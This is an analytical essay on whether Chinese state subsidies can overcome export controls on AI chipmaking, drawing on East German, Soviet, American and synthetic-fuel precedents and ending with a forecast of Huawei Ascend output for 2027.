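This account comes from *Werner Hartmann und der Aufbau der Mikroelektronikindustrie in der DDR* (Augustine, 2003), which relies heavily on memoirs that Hartmann wrote after the authorities removed him in 1974. He had reason to blame others, but an official report from 1963 also criticised the neglect. Augustine concludes that the government gave microelectronics high priority only in the late 1970s, too late to catch up. *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2014) reports that the Central Committee learned in 1977 that East Germany was up to nine years behind the leaders in microelectronics.

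Stokes calculates that East Germany spent about 20 billion marks on microelectronics research and development between 1981 and 1988. In 1986 the leadership adopted a programme for denser chips that provided 2.2 billion marks for research from 1987 to 1990 and another 6.4 billion for factories and equipment. In April 1988 Gerhard Schürer, the head of the State Planning Commission, put total microelectronics investment for 1986–90 at about 15 billion marks. These sums overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice.

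The spending did raise output. Electronics production grew almost ninefold between 1970 and 1988, while total industrial output little more than doubled. But the industry struggled with advanced memory chips. At the end of 1987, East German factories still could not make 64-kilobit chips steadily with an acceptable yield, although engineers had finished a prototype of the 256-kilobit chip that October, a year ahead of plan.

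On 12 September 1988, engineers from Carl Zeiss Jena, the optics company leading the project, presented a one-megabit memory chip to East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker. Toshiba had been mass-producing such chips for two years. Marotz says that the Dresden research centre made only small quantities and that each chip would have cost 100 times as much as Toshiba's. That autumn Honecker took a sample to Moscow to show Mikhail Gorbachev. Stokes thinks the sample may well have been bought in the West.

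A hundredfold difference in cost is typical only of a few hand-built samples. In October 1989, after Honecker's fall, Schürer, Beil and three other senior officials gave his successor a frank account of the economy, *Analyse der ökonomischen Lage der DDR mit Schlußfolgerungen* (1989). They put the cost of the country's microelectronic products at several times the international level. Supporting the products' domestic use and export took over 3 billion marks a year, which by the report's figures was nearly a third of a normal year's planned growth in national income.

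### The dispute over new chip factories

In a personal paper to Honecker in 1988, Schürer proposed that East Germany keep developing microelectronics but build no more chip factories for the time being. The money would go instead to makers of machine tools, printing presses and other machinery that sold well abroad. He also wanted to test every project, however important, against world market prices.

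Honecker passed the paper to Günter Mittag, the party's economics chief, whose reply appears in Mittag and Honecker's *Die „Schürer-Mittag-Kontroverse“ im SED-Politbüro, Mai 1988* (1988). Mittag called the idea of holding back microelectronics incomprehensible and wrong. He quoted Honecker's view that the country had no chance of keeping up without its own chips.

Export figures also supported Mittag's case. East Germany received 442 marks for every 100 marks' worth of computers, at domestic prices, that the state-owned maker Robotron exported to other socialist countries. Those customers could not buy freely from IBM, so they paid high prices for inferior machines. Huawei similarly profits from its Chinese customers' lack of alternatives. East German electronics did worse in capitalist markets, where exporters planned to receive 95 marks for every 100 marks' worth of goods, and only 56 for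 some electronic typewriters.

The leaders knew the chip programme was expensive and funded it partly for strategic independence. But Schürer had asked only for a price test and a pause in building, not an end to the programme, and Mittag refused the pause. A chip manager who followed the dispute would have learned that high costs did not threaten his next factory, and that expectation makes a budget constraint soft.

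In the same papers, Mittag wrote that the pace of production depended at the time on deliveries of electronic components. The Soviet Union had promised components worth 607 million marks for 1987 but delivered 363 million marks' worth, about 60%. The one-megabit chip required 84 types of production equipment. East Germany, the Soviet Union and their allies had agreed on who would develop 69 of them, which left 15 without a supplier inside the bloc. Early in 1988 the project had only about half the equipment it needed for pilot production and was 30% short of staff, according to Stokes. The next project, a four-megabit chip, had 20 researchers instead of the planned 100.

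Western suppliers could fill some of these gaps, but they wanted hard currency, meaning money they could spend outside the bloc. East Germany could create its own marks to pay wages and builders, but not West German marks or dollars. Schürer and colleagues reported that the country's planned hard-currency income for 1989 would cover only about 35% of its hard-currency spending, and the rest had to come from loans and other sources. East German chipmakers therefore had a soft budget for domestic spending but a fairly hard one for buying from abroad, where the best machines were.

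Making a product at home did not always save foreign currency. Under one plan, an East German video recorder would have needed imported parts worth 800 Valutamarks (the state's unit for hard-currency trade) in 1990, while a complete imported recorder cost 450 to 500.

### Separating the causes

East Germany would probably have made fewer chips, and no one-megabit chip at all, if its factories had needed to cover their costs, so soft budgets did not by themselves keep output small. The damage came from what the leaders chose to make and what they gave up to make it. According to Schürer's report, the country was developing and producing a broad range of chips because it had not divided the work well enough with its allies. Stokes argues that East Germany could have left the most advanced chips to richer countries, made simpler ones and spread their use through the rest of industry. Under a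 harder budget, its leaders would have had to consider that option sooner.

The embargo did the most harm in the 1980s, when East Germany had become ready to spend. Toshiba had supplied equipment and technical help, and in 1981 an East German chip manager threatened to break off business unless it provided more, including advice on the yield of 16-kilobit chips. Toshiba withdrew from the cooperation in early 1982 under pressure from Washington. In January 1989 the secret police, the Stasi, reported that series production of the one-megabit chip was at risk because one machine was missing. Agents had bought the machine in the United States and got it as far as Argentina, but the plane meant to take it onward did not get permission to take off.

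Central planning helps explain why Hartmann's builders kept disappearing and why Soviet metals were too poor for the Yerevan plant, while export controls cannot explain either. Planners set factories production quotas, and in 1971 the CIA reported that computer plants relaxed their quality standards to meet them. Customers then had to install and repair the machines themselves, and sometimes changed the circuits so much that standard programs would no longer run. Research institutes designed computers without much thought for how a factory would build them. Soviet factories could meet their quotas despite such faults, whereas a firm with paying customers and competitors would have lost sales.

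Small production runs made every other problem worse. American chipmakers said, either to the CIA's analysts or publicly, that their high yields were due in large part to huge volumes, which exposed faults in the process quickly. Irwin and Klenow found that each doubling of cumulative output cut the cost of memory chips by 20%. The CIA put Soviet output of microprocessors at between a hundredth and a thousandth of its rivals'. If the same 20% rate applied, a rough calculation puts Soviet costs at about four to nine times as high. That is close to the "several times" in Schürer's report, and to an earlier estimate, cited by Stokes, of five to ten times. The match may be partly luck, because the calculation mixes two countries and two kinds of chip. But low volume could account for most of the extra cost, even without waste or bad management.

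Secrecy is the hardest cause to measure. The CIA thought Soviet organisations duplicated a lot of work because they did not know what others were doing. In East Germany, the Stasi helped the chip industry by obtaining embargoed machines but harmed it by policing the people who used them. Buthmann's study of Zeiss describes how the Stasi's obsession with security had a disastrous effect on staff selection and motivation.

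Planning and low volume probably account for most of the Soviet shortage of ordinary computers. In East Germany's last decade, the embargo, the lack of hard currency and the country's small size mattered more. Size mattered because each generation of chips needed many more engineers than the last. Intel's first microprocessor took nine person-months of work in 1971, and its first 32-bit processor, ten years later, took 100 person-years. In 1986 the head of East Germany's main chipmaker told Honecker he needed about 400 more circuit designers to develop a 32-bit processor by 1990.

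### Where the comparison with China holds

China's share of world AI chip output is not much larger than the Soviet Union's share of microprocessor output was. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, or about 1% if it uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The CIA put Soviet microprocessor output in 1983 at 0.1–1% of the non-Communist world's. The comparison is rough because the Huawei figures measure computing power, while the CIA's count chips.

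A small fraction of output can still meet the needs the state cares about most. If the Chinese military wanted 50,000 accelerators, it would need about 3% of the 1.5 million that Huawei is likely to make in 2026, and the Soviet record suggests that China would supply them. But training leading AI models and running them for hundreds of millions of people requires chips in high volume, and the Soviet Union's priority system never supplied a high-volume use.

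The one-megabit chip also shows that a working sample does not guarantee volume production. East Germany had a working design and held a ceremony for it, but its engineers lacked half the equipment needed for pilot production. CXMT's first small batches of HBM3E deserve similar caution until the company shows that it can make them in quantity. SMIC has already shown this for its 7 nm process, as Huawei has sold phones with those chips since 2023.

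### Where it fails

China's chipmakers can sell ordinary chips to a vast domestic electronics industry, which the Soviet bloc never had. SMIC's factories are nearly full, and CXMT sells large volumes of ordinary memory. Chinese engineers therefore have the production volume that Soviet factories lacked, at least on processes that phones and AI chips share. This volume helps less with HBM, where CXMT has to learn stacking almost from the beginning.

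Most Chinese firms also face competition. CXMT and YMTC compete with Samsung and SK Hynix in memory, and Huawei has to win over customers who prefer Nvidia. But SMIC has almost no Chinese rival in advanced foundry work, so that part of the industry is closer to the Soviet model.

China's access to equipment differs even more from East Germany's. East German agents tried to smuggle in single machines, while Chinese buyers legally stocked up on DUV machines that ASML still services. The Soviet precedent would become more relevant if ASML stopped servicing them, because Chinese factories would then depend on domestic parts and tools, whatever their quality.

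China is also not short of foreign currency, because it exports so much. Its obstacle to buying a banned machine or memory stack is finding a seller, whereas East Germany often could not afford the equipment it found for sale.

Dresden's later history suggests that its engineers were not the main problem. Hundreds of technology companies now operate between Dresden and Chemnitz, in a region known as Silicon Saxony. *Made in GDR* (Park, 2019) traces their success to the Politburo's 1986 decision to back microelectronics. Those companies grew up after reunification, when they could buy Western machines and sell to Western customers. SMIC already has many of the machines and a large home market, so the Soviet bloc's failure is weak evidence that China's yields will stay low. It is better evidence that a state can pay for a factory and still lack a material or machine the factory needs.

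## Weapons programmes and fuel made under embargo

Other states have paid far more than the market price for something they needed, and some of them got large amounts of it. In the 1960s the US government bought chips that almost nobody else would buy at the price. Germany and South Africa made petrol from coal when imported oil was much cheaper. Soviet officials in the 1930s were just as willing to pay for steam-powered aircraft engines, but none of the engines they funded powered a flight.

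### Chips for missiles and the Apollo computer

An integrated circuit puts several transistors and their wiring on one piece of semiconductor. Engineers at two American companies, Texas Instruments and Fairchild, worked out how to make them in 1958 and 1959. The first ones replaced only a handful of components and cost many times as much as the separate parts, but they were small and light, which mattered in a missile. The Computer History Museum's timeline entry *1962* describes a demonstration computer from 1961 in which 587 integrated circuits did the work of 8,500 ordinary components.

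IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against using integrated circuits in its 360 computers. In 1962 NASA chose them for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II nuclear missile. In *Anteing Up*, Slomovic (1988) credits those two decisions with bringing the circuits into large-scale production. The table combines her sales figures with average prices from the economist John Tilton, whose 1971 study was one of her sources.

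| Year | Sales | Government share | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | $16 million | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | $41 million | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | $79 million | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | $148 million | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | $228 million | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | $312 million | 37% | $2.33 |

These shares are uncertain. Mowery's *Federal policy and the development of semiconductors, computer hardware, and computer software* gives the same total for 1965 but a government share of 55%, falling to 10% by 1978.

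Dividing sales by price gives about 80,000 circuits in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Cumulative output doubled between 11 and 12 times over those years, and the price fell by about 23% with each doubling. Tilton estimated that each doubling cut production costs by 20–30%, so learning could explain the entire price drop, though competition probably contributed.

The government therefore paid for most of the early production and the learning that came with it. By the end of 1964 it had bought $54 million of the $61 million of circuits sold, and the price had fallen by 63%. Commercial buyers then accounted for most of the growth. Their purchases rose ninefold between 1965 and 1968, while the government's doubled, and commercial demand kept growing after the missile orders levelled off. But government orders alone would have produced much of the learning. If the government had been the only customer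 and had still bought as many circuits as it did, the same 23% rule would put the 1968 price at about $3.20 instead of $2.33.

Apollo and Minuteman II were strategic programmes, but their suppliers still had to deliver. In February 1962 the MIT laboratory designing the Apollo computer ordered 100 circuits from Fairchild at $43.50 each, according to EEJournal. Two months later it paid $29.10 each. Fairchild shipped within days, while the laboratory was still waiting for 64 circuits from Texas Instruments at $1,000 each. That autumn Texas Instruments won a contract for 13 custom circuit designs for Minuteman II, and by 1965 Minuteman was the largest single user of integrated circuits, according to the Computer History Museum.

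Mowery compares the prospect of military supply contracts to a prize, because it led Texas Instruments to spend its own money inventing the integrated circuit. The armed forces also required each supplier to help a second company make an identical part, which spread manufacturing knowledge through the industry. They did worse at picking the winning technology through their own research programmes. The Army spent $26 million between 1957 and 1963 on another way to shrink electronics, and the integrated circuit fitted none of the services' programmes.

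Slomovic also reports yields from the 1970s that many forecasters today would find alarmingly low. For a typical mature chip, 26% of the possible dies became working packaged parts, and for the 1103, then a new memory chip, 9% did. Private companies with hard budgets could operate at such yields because buyers paid enough for the working chips.

The American government found it harder to get the chips it wanted once it was a minor customer. By 1979 military and aerospace buyers accounted for only 10% of American semiconductor sales, and chipmakers preferred to design for other customers. That year the Pentagon started a programme to develop very fast military chips. By 1988 the programme's cost was approaching $1 billion and its contractors had made working chips, but only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving them. Managers of other weapons programmes did not want to risk using an expensive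 new part.

American chipmakers in the 1960s could also buy any machine or material they needed, since nobody was embargoing them. A large order therefore led to more production, which improved yields. Chinese state orders can have the same effect at SMIC only while it has the machines to make the extra wafers.

### Soviet engines and the limits of official patience

Defence research seems a likely place to find soft budgets, because its results are secret and its customers care more about performance than cost. The historian Mark Harrison tested this using Soviet archives. By the 1930s, propeller aircraft with piston engines were approaching their limits of speed and altitude, and nobody knew what would replace them. Harrison explains in *The Market for Inventions* that officials had to fund research they understood less well than the designers asking for money.

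Officials responded by funding rival projects in instalments and comparing their progress. Harrison (2003), in *The Political Economy of a Soviet Military R&D Failure*, counts 11 projects for steam-powered aircraft engines between 1932 and 1939, probably as many as in the rest of the world. An oil-fired boiler would make steam to drive a turbine and propeller, and a condenser would turn the steam back into water. Steam turbines already powered ships, but boilers and condensers were heavy. A typical Soviet design weighed 1 kilogram per horsepower, compared with 0.6–0.7 for the best piston engines of the late 1930s.

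At a review in August 1936, a designer said that testing his turbine would take about a million roubles. Mikhail Kaganovich, the deputy minister for heavy industry, interrupted to say he could provide it. He told another designer, "Whatever it costs I'll pay", if the man could get an aircraft off the ground. He also complained that he could not sit for three years without results, but he kept paying. Harrison explains the continued funding with Dewatripont and Maskin's model of the soft budget, since part of the money was already spent.

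Inventors learned how to get money out of this system. *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions* (Harrison, 2004) describes how they appealed over their superiors' heads, sometimes to Stalin, and began work without permission so that they had results to show. They cited reports of foreign progress to ask for more money, and when there were no reports, they argued that foreigners must be working in secret. Some proposed merging rival teams into their own. They also guarded their work from each other. One engineer who was supposed to help with a steam turbine could not get a pass to the factory for a year.

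By the end of 1937 the steam projects had cost about 20 million roubles, and the head of one design bureau wanted 10 million more. Officials then lost patience. Five of the six remaining projects ended in 1938 and the last in 1939. The steam projects lasted about three years on average. Harrison thinks the decision was timely, since American and British companies were still working on steam engines for aircraft in about 1943.

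Soviet defence budgets were soft for a single project but fairly hard in total. Steam engines took about 3% of the money planned for military research, and the government didn't spend everything it planned. In 1937 it spent 67 million of the 136 million roubles planned for military research. Officials could also have designers arrested, which Harrison argues partly made up for the state's reluctance to cut off their organisations' money.

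Arrests and sudden cuts could stop good projects too. The police arrested Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, in 1938, and others flew his rocket-powered glider in 1940. Arkhip Liul'ka began work on a jet engine in 1936, but the government shelved it in 1941 in favour of a rocket fighter project that ended in disaster in early 1943. Liul'ka wrote to Stalin in May 1942 and got permission to resume. By 1945 his work was roughly as advanced as the British inventor Frank Whittle's had been in 1939.

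Lack of money may explain part of that delay. Harrison estimates that all Soviet work on jet and rocket engines for aircraft in the 1930s and 1940s cost at most about $10 million, while Germany spent about $2 billion on the V-2 rocket alone. But Andrei Kostikov's rocket fighter received 25 million roubles in 1943, about as much as two leading aircraft design bureaus combined. The project still failed, and Kostikov spent a year in prison.

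Progress was much faster once other countries had shown what worked. In 1946 the British government agreed to sell the Soviet Union 55 Rolls-Royce jet engines of two types. Soviet factories adapted both types, and by 1948 one powered the MiG-15 fighter. Designers were less keen on copying, because it brought them no fame as inventors, so the state offered large prizes. One designer, Liul'ka, received 600,000 roubles in 1948, a hundred times his monthly pay two years earlier.

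### Petrol from coal

Germany between the wars had plenty of coal and little oil. In 1913 Friedrich Bergius had patented a way to turn coal into oil by reacting it with hydrogen at high pressure, and the chemical company IG Farben opened a large coal-to-oil plant at Leuna in 1927. In the 1920s Franz Fischer and Hans Tropsch developed another method, which turns coal into gas and passes the gas over a catalyst to make liquid fuel. Both methods worked, but the petrol they produced cost several times as much as imported petrol.

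In December 1933 the new Nazi government agreed to guarantee IG Farben a price for ten years that would cover its costs and a 5% return on its capital. In exchange, the company would expand Leuna to 350,000 tonnes a year. This was strategic purchasing because the government had decided in advance to pay the price, although a price based on costs gives a producer little reason to save money.

Output lagged behind the government's ambitions for years. In 1936 Hitler demanded self-sufficiency in fuel within 18 months, yet in 1938 Germany still imported well over half its oil. The synthetic fuel plants needed large high-pressure vessels, and their builders competed with arms factories for steel. By early 1944, 25 plants were making about 124,000 barrels a day, including most of the air force's fuel. Allied bombers began attacking them that May. American investigators later found that monthly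 output had fallen from 316,000 tons to 17,000 by September.

South Africa also had coal and no oil. Its state-owned company Sasol began making fuel at a small plant in 1955, using the Fischer-Tropsch method. Arab producers stopped selling oil to the country in 1973, and the government approved a much larger plant in 1974. Iran, by then South Africa's main supplier, stopped selling to it after the 1979 revolution, and the government approved a near-copy of the larger plant that year. Together the two plants cost about 6 billion rand and eventually made around 150,000 barrels a day. The 1974 plant took more than five years from approval to production, and the copy took about three.

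The sanctions on South Africa mainly targeted oil. They did not stop Sasol from hiring Fluor, an American engineering company, to manage construction or from buying foreign equipment. Each new plant needed coal, steel and builders, which money could buy, so higher spending led to more fuel after a few years. China's chipmakers, by contrast, face controls on chipmaking machines, the equivalent of Sasol's reactors.

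Japan's government was as determined as Germany's to make synthetic fuel, but its engineering industry was weaker. Japan had coal at home and in occupied Manchuria, knew the German methods, and in 1937 adopted a plan to make about 14 million barrels a year by 1943. It reached only about a tenth of that, largely because it could not get enough high-pressure equipment and special steel.

### Why soft budgets suit some targets better

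In *Innovation and Bureaucracy under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (1998), the economists Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu studied how funders weed out bad ideas when nobody can be sure at the start which new ideas will work. A funder that can commit to stopping failures can try many ideas and see which succeed. One that cannot has to choose beforehand, usually through a bureaucracy, which will reject some good ideas and delay others.

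Qian and Xu's earlier paper, *Innovation and financial constraints in centralised and decentralised economies* (1992), described the problem as being too early to know whether a project will work, and then too late to stop it. The same weakness made Dewatripont and Maskin's bank keep lending, but here it also changes which ideas get initial funding.

In an example with numbers chosen only for illustration, five inventors each have an idea, and only one of the ideas is good. Each inventor spends 1 on early research to learn whether the idea is good. Development then costs 10. A good idea returns 30, a gain of 19. A bad one needs another 5 to produce anything and then returns 8, an overall loss of 8. But once development is over, the first 11 is already spent, so a funder will pay another 5 to get 8.

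If the funder can refuse that last payment, inventors with bad ideas have no reason to continue, so they give up after the early research. The funder can then back all five ideas. It gains 19 on the good one and loses 1 on each of the other four, for a net gain of 15. If it cannot refuse, it loses 32 on the four bad ideas, for a net loss of 13.

The funder with the soft budget can instead ask a committee to choose one idea. The funder gains 19 if the committee is right and loses 8 if it is wrong. To match the other funder's 15, the committee has to be right about 85% of the time, which may be possible when the target is well understood. If the committee can only guess, it will be right one time in five and the funder will lose money on average. The funder should then fund nothing, and the good idea goes undeveloped.

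The model therefore predicts that states with soft budgets will do better when they know what they are trying to make. Synthetic fuel fits this prediction well because both methods of making it existed before the German and South African governments paid for large plants. Officials had to decide how much to build, but they already knew the chemistry would work.

Integrated circuits also fit this pattern. In the 1950s, nobody knew how best to shrink electronics. Companies tried different approaches, partly with their own money, and the government placed its large orders after one approach worked. The government could abandon the approaches it had favoured with little loss because it had not designed its missiles around them.

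The history of Soviet engines fits the soft-budget model only in part. The Soviet Union was slow to develop the jet engine and quick to copy one, as the model predicts. But its officials backed many rival projects and then closed whole lines of research, rather than relying on choosing winners beforehand. They ended work on steam power earlier than some Western companies did. Fixed funding totals and fear partly substituted for a hard budget, though they stopped good projects along with bad ones.

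Japan's synthetic fuel programme fits the model worst. The process was known and the state was willing to pay, so the model does not predict such a large shortfall. The model concerns the choice of projects and assumes that a funder can buy what the chosen project needs. Under an embargo, a forecaster has to check that assumption separately.

### Copying a 7 nm process and inventing a lithography machine

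SMIC's engineers knew that 7 nm chips could be made on DUV machines, and roughly which steps the process required, because TSMC had been making them that way since 2018. They also had the machines. This resembles the Soviet copying of British jet engines. Most of the remaining work was practice on more wafers, which a state that covers losses is well placed to fund.

N+3 is less of a copy, because TSMC used EUV to reach a similar density and SMIC had to find its own way to print the finest wiring. The goal is still clear, and engineers can measure their progress towards it. More money should therefore continue to raise yields, though probably more slowly than at 7 nm.

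An EUV machine is harder to classify. Inventing one from nothing would have been very uncertain, but Chinese engineers already know that it can be done and what light ASML uses. They are in a better position than jet engine designers in 1932, who did not know whether such an engine would ever work, so a committee can choose a sensible overall design.

Most of the uncertainty is about the parts. The machine needs a powerful light source, extremely smooth mirrors and stages that move a wafer with great precision, and these must work together for months without long stops. ASML relies on specialist suppliers, and export controls cover much of what they make. China must therefore reproduce several industries at once, so its position is closer to Japan's with synthetic fuel than to Sasol's. There are also competing ways to produce the light, and a soft budget could do harm by funding a failing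 one for too long or, if officials lose patience, by ending a promising one.

DUV machines fall between the two. The technology is older and Chinese factories have many examples to study, but, as with chips, studying the finished product does not reveal how it was made. Liul'ka did not get his own jet engine into an aircraft until 1947, 11 years after he began, even though a working foreign engine had proved the idea.

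Extra Chinese spending is a reason to expect more working 7 nm dies within a year or two, as long as SMIC has machines to run. It is also a reason to give more weight to early dates for a Chinese EUV machine, but a prototype or a large budget is only weak evidence of when factories will have dozens of these machines.

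## How forecasts have fared and how to make them

Since 2020, forecasts of Chinese chipmaking have been both too high and too low, sometimes by a factor of four or more. Forecasters often erred by overlooking a source of parts, or by counting one plentiful part and assuming that the supply of the others would match it. Few erred by misjudging SMIC's yield or Beijing's willingness to pay. Outsiders cannot count Huawei's accelerators, so the later figures used to check these forecasts are also estimates.

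### The 10 nm limit

In December 2020 the US Commerce Department tried to stop SMIC from making chips at 10 nm and below. According to CSIS, officials hoped the October 2022 controls would push the company back to technology less advanced than 14 nm. These policy aims rested on an expectation that the controls would work, though they were not forecasts. SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022, 13 months before Huawei's phone made them widely known.

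The expectation was about what SMIC could make at all, not how many chips or at what cost. It failed because the department wrote its licence rules in a way that let SMIC buy machines, which state money helped pay for. Under the 2020 rule, officials were to presume refusal only for equipment "uniquely required" at 10 nm and below. Industry sources told CSIS that a factory can sometimes reuse more than 90% of its 14 nm equipment for 7 nm, so very little was uniquely required. Suppliers pointed this out in their applications, and the department approved 188 licences for sales to SMIC, worth nearly $42 billion, between November 2020 and April 2021.

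### The 200,000 estimate

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported the figure as the number of chips Huawei could make. Kessler also warned against a false sense of security, because China was catching up quickly.

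Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends that year, four times Kessler's ceiling of 200,000. Huawei's sales also support a figure well above that ceiling. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, the company earned $7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025. At the early-2026 price of about 90,000 yuan ($13,400) for a 910C, that revenue would equal sales of 560,000 chips. If Huawei had sold only 200,000, the average price would have been $37,500.

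Most of the gap probably comes from foreign parts. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them single-die 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 two-die 910Cs. Those chips contain 2.0–2.2 million logic dies. If a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei needed 2.5–2.8 million. It had obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC, enough for both years without any from SMIC. Huawei did use some SMIC dies, but the memory was largely Korean. The 800,000 chips are therefore almost no evidence that subsidies overcame low yield.

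Kessler's word "capacity" could mean either chips made entirely from Chinese parts or every Ascend that Huawei could finish. His ceiling was generous for the first, since CXMT made hardly any HBM in 2025, but far too low for the second.

Others were slow to revise their numbers. In December 2025, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), described 800,000 chips for 2025 as a "very aggressive" assumption and double the highest public estimate. But Patel and colleagues had published a figure of 805,000 three months earlier. CFR's argument still held, because even with 800,000 chips Huawei would have produced only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia.

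The cost argument has had few clean tests. TechInsights judged that SMIC's N+3 process would not be viable for data-centre chips, but Huawei then put the Ascend 950 into mass production on it. Morgan Stanley cut its revenue forecast because of poor yields and later raised part of that forecast. Both cases suggest that forecasters gave too much weight to commercial viability, but the sample is small, and Huawei's smaller dies partly explain the first case.

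### Estimates that were too high

Some analysts who took SMIC seriously overestimated how many AI chips it would produce. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) calculated in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that 30,000 wafers a month could support more than 10 million dies the size of Nvidia's H100 each year, "even with 50% yields". The following month, CSIS suggested that SMIC could make perhaps 10 million AI chips a year if it used its planned 7 nm capacity for them. Two years later, Huawei made an estimated 800,000 accelerators, many with dies made by TSMC.

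Both estimates described what the wafers could support, though a reader could easily mistake them for predictions of output. The assumed yield was also high. Patel, Ahmad and Xie had heard that SMIC's defect density was about 0.14 per cm², at which the Poisson formula gives a yield of only 32% for a die that large. Using that yield lowers the 10 million figure to about 7 million, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. SMIC used many of its wafers for phone chips, and Washington restricted HBM in December 2024. The 2023 analysis had correctly noted that no controls yet covered HBM or advanced packaging equipment.

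The same analysts did better on technology. They predicted a Chinese 5 nm chip in 2025 or 2026, with large AI chips soon after. SMIC's N+3 process arrived on that schedule, but it fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, fewer than the 130 million the analysts had thought possible.

The House Select Committee on China (2025) objected in December to the decision to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, citing a press report that officials had relied on an estimate of "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI now expects about 430,000. The officials' estimate would have been reasonable if SMIC's logic dies were the only limit, since Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could build over 5 million 910Cs that year if it had the memory. The officials may have repeated the error of 2023, after the controls on HBM had made it much more serious.

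The committee, by contrast, doubted that China could make the 910C "at scale, or even at all", because a teardown had found foreign dies and memory inside. But finding out where Huawei got its parts doesn't establish what SMIC could have supplied.

Patel and colleagues made the opposite error in 2025 and forecast too few chips. They predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, because they did not expect it to build half its chips with slower memory.

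### Reported plans for 2026

Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies for 2026. The Wall Street Journal later reported a plan to ship 1.5 million Ascends. These figures aren't directly comparable because the first is in dies and the second is in accelerators. Bloomberg's sources described 600,000 two-die 910Cs and 100,000 units of a new four-die chip, which is 1.6 million dies but only 700,000 accelerators. The die figure also factored in Huawei's existing inventory and its own guesses about yield. The plan the Journal reported has 800,000 more accelerators. Nearly all of that difference is the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, the version without HBM, which Bloomberg's sources did not mention.

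Huawei's expected revenue casts some doubt on the higher plan. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, based on orders already received. Guancha's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*, a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting, puts the price of a 950PR at about 60,000 yuan early in the year and more than 80,000 by September. At the early prices, 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in $12.5 billion before Huawei sold any of the more expensive 950DTs. Huawei may have received more orders since, and it keeps some chips for its own cloud business. But if revenue per chip stayed at the 2025 level, $12 billion would mean about 1.3 million accelerators, not 1.5 million.

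### A forecast for 2027

A forecaster should start by deciding what to count. The example here is the number of Ascend accelerators that Huawei finishes in 2027, wherever their parts come from, measured in Ascend 950 equivalents. The faster Ascend 960 is due that year and will probably need about twice as much silicon as the 950, because Huawei will make it on the same process. Counting each 960 as two 950s is accurate enough if its memory doubles too.

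The next step is to stop testing whether production is profitable. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2023 that making 5 nm chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55–60% but total process costs by only about 20%, before yield losses. Huawei can absorb that increase at today's accelerator prices, and Beijing can cover it if necessary. The forecast then uses yield only to calculate how many usable dies each wafer gives.

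The next step is to estimate the physical inputs. For logic dies, suppose Huawei gets 20,000 wafers a month for AI chips (range 10,000 to 40,000) and 40% of the dies are usable (range 20% to 60%). Each wafer has room for 143 dies, each accelerator takes two, and 80% of packages work. Those dies would support 5.5 million accelerators a year, with a range of 1.4 million to 16 million.

A memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so the chips of 2027 depend on the HBM wafers that CXMT starts between August 2026 and July 2027. On the schedule that Epoch AI uses, CXMT's HBM production rises steadily from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 55,000 at the end of 2027. That would give about 385,000 wafers in those twelve months. But Downing found no Chinese company making HBM in volume in late November 2026, when CXMT should have been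 close to 30,000 wafers a month. A six-month delay would cut the total to about 235,000.

Epoch AI assumes that in 2027 Huawei will get 70% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, which is a tenth as large. Huawei would then receive the output of about 188,000 wafers. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 imply roughly 13 working stacks per wafer, which would give Huawei 2.4 million stacks. That is enough for 610,000 accelerators with four stacks each, of which about 490,000 would work. If CXMT is a full year late, the number falls to about 220,000. If CXMT is on time and gets 20 stacks from each wafer, the number rises to 1.2 million.

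| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators that logic dies would support | 1.4 million | 5.5 million | 16 million |
| With Chinese HBM | 0.2 million | 0.5 million | 1.2 million |
| With smuggled HBM | None | 0.1 million | 0.4 million |
| With slower memory instead of HBM | 0.5 million | 0.8 million | 1.2 million |
| Accelerators that all memory would support | 0.7 million | 1.4 million | 2.8 million |

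The rows for smuggled and slower memory are judgements based on Epoch AI's figures for 2026. The table omits the foreign stockpile because Epoch AI expects Huawei to have used it up. Power and packaging are unlikely to limit the total, because it is so close to the 2026 total.

Memory sets the limit in every column. Logic would become the limit only if SMIC did very badly while memory supply did well. At about half an H100 per accelerator, the central figure is 700,000 H100-equivalents, below Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 for 2026. Huawei loses about 340,000 H100-equivalents when the 910Cs built with stockpiled memory run out, and memory from CXMT makes up only part of that loss. If CXMT were on schedule, output would be roughly flat.

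Money can change little of this before the end of 2027. To help by then, new HBM lines would have to start processing wafers by July, so CXMT would need to have most of the tools already. A larger subsidy could still lead CXMT to supply more of the slower memory, which it already makes in volume. The subsidy would mainly affect accelerators in 2028 and later.

### Weighting the scenarios

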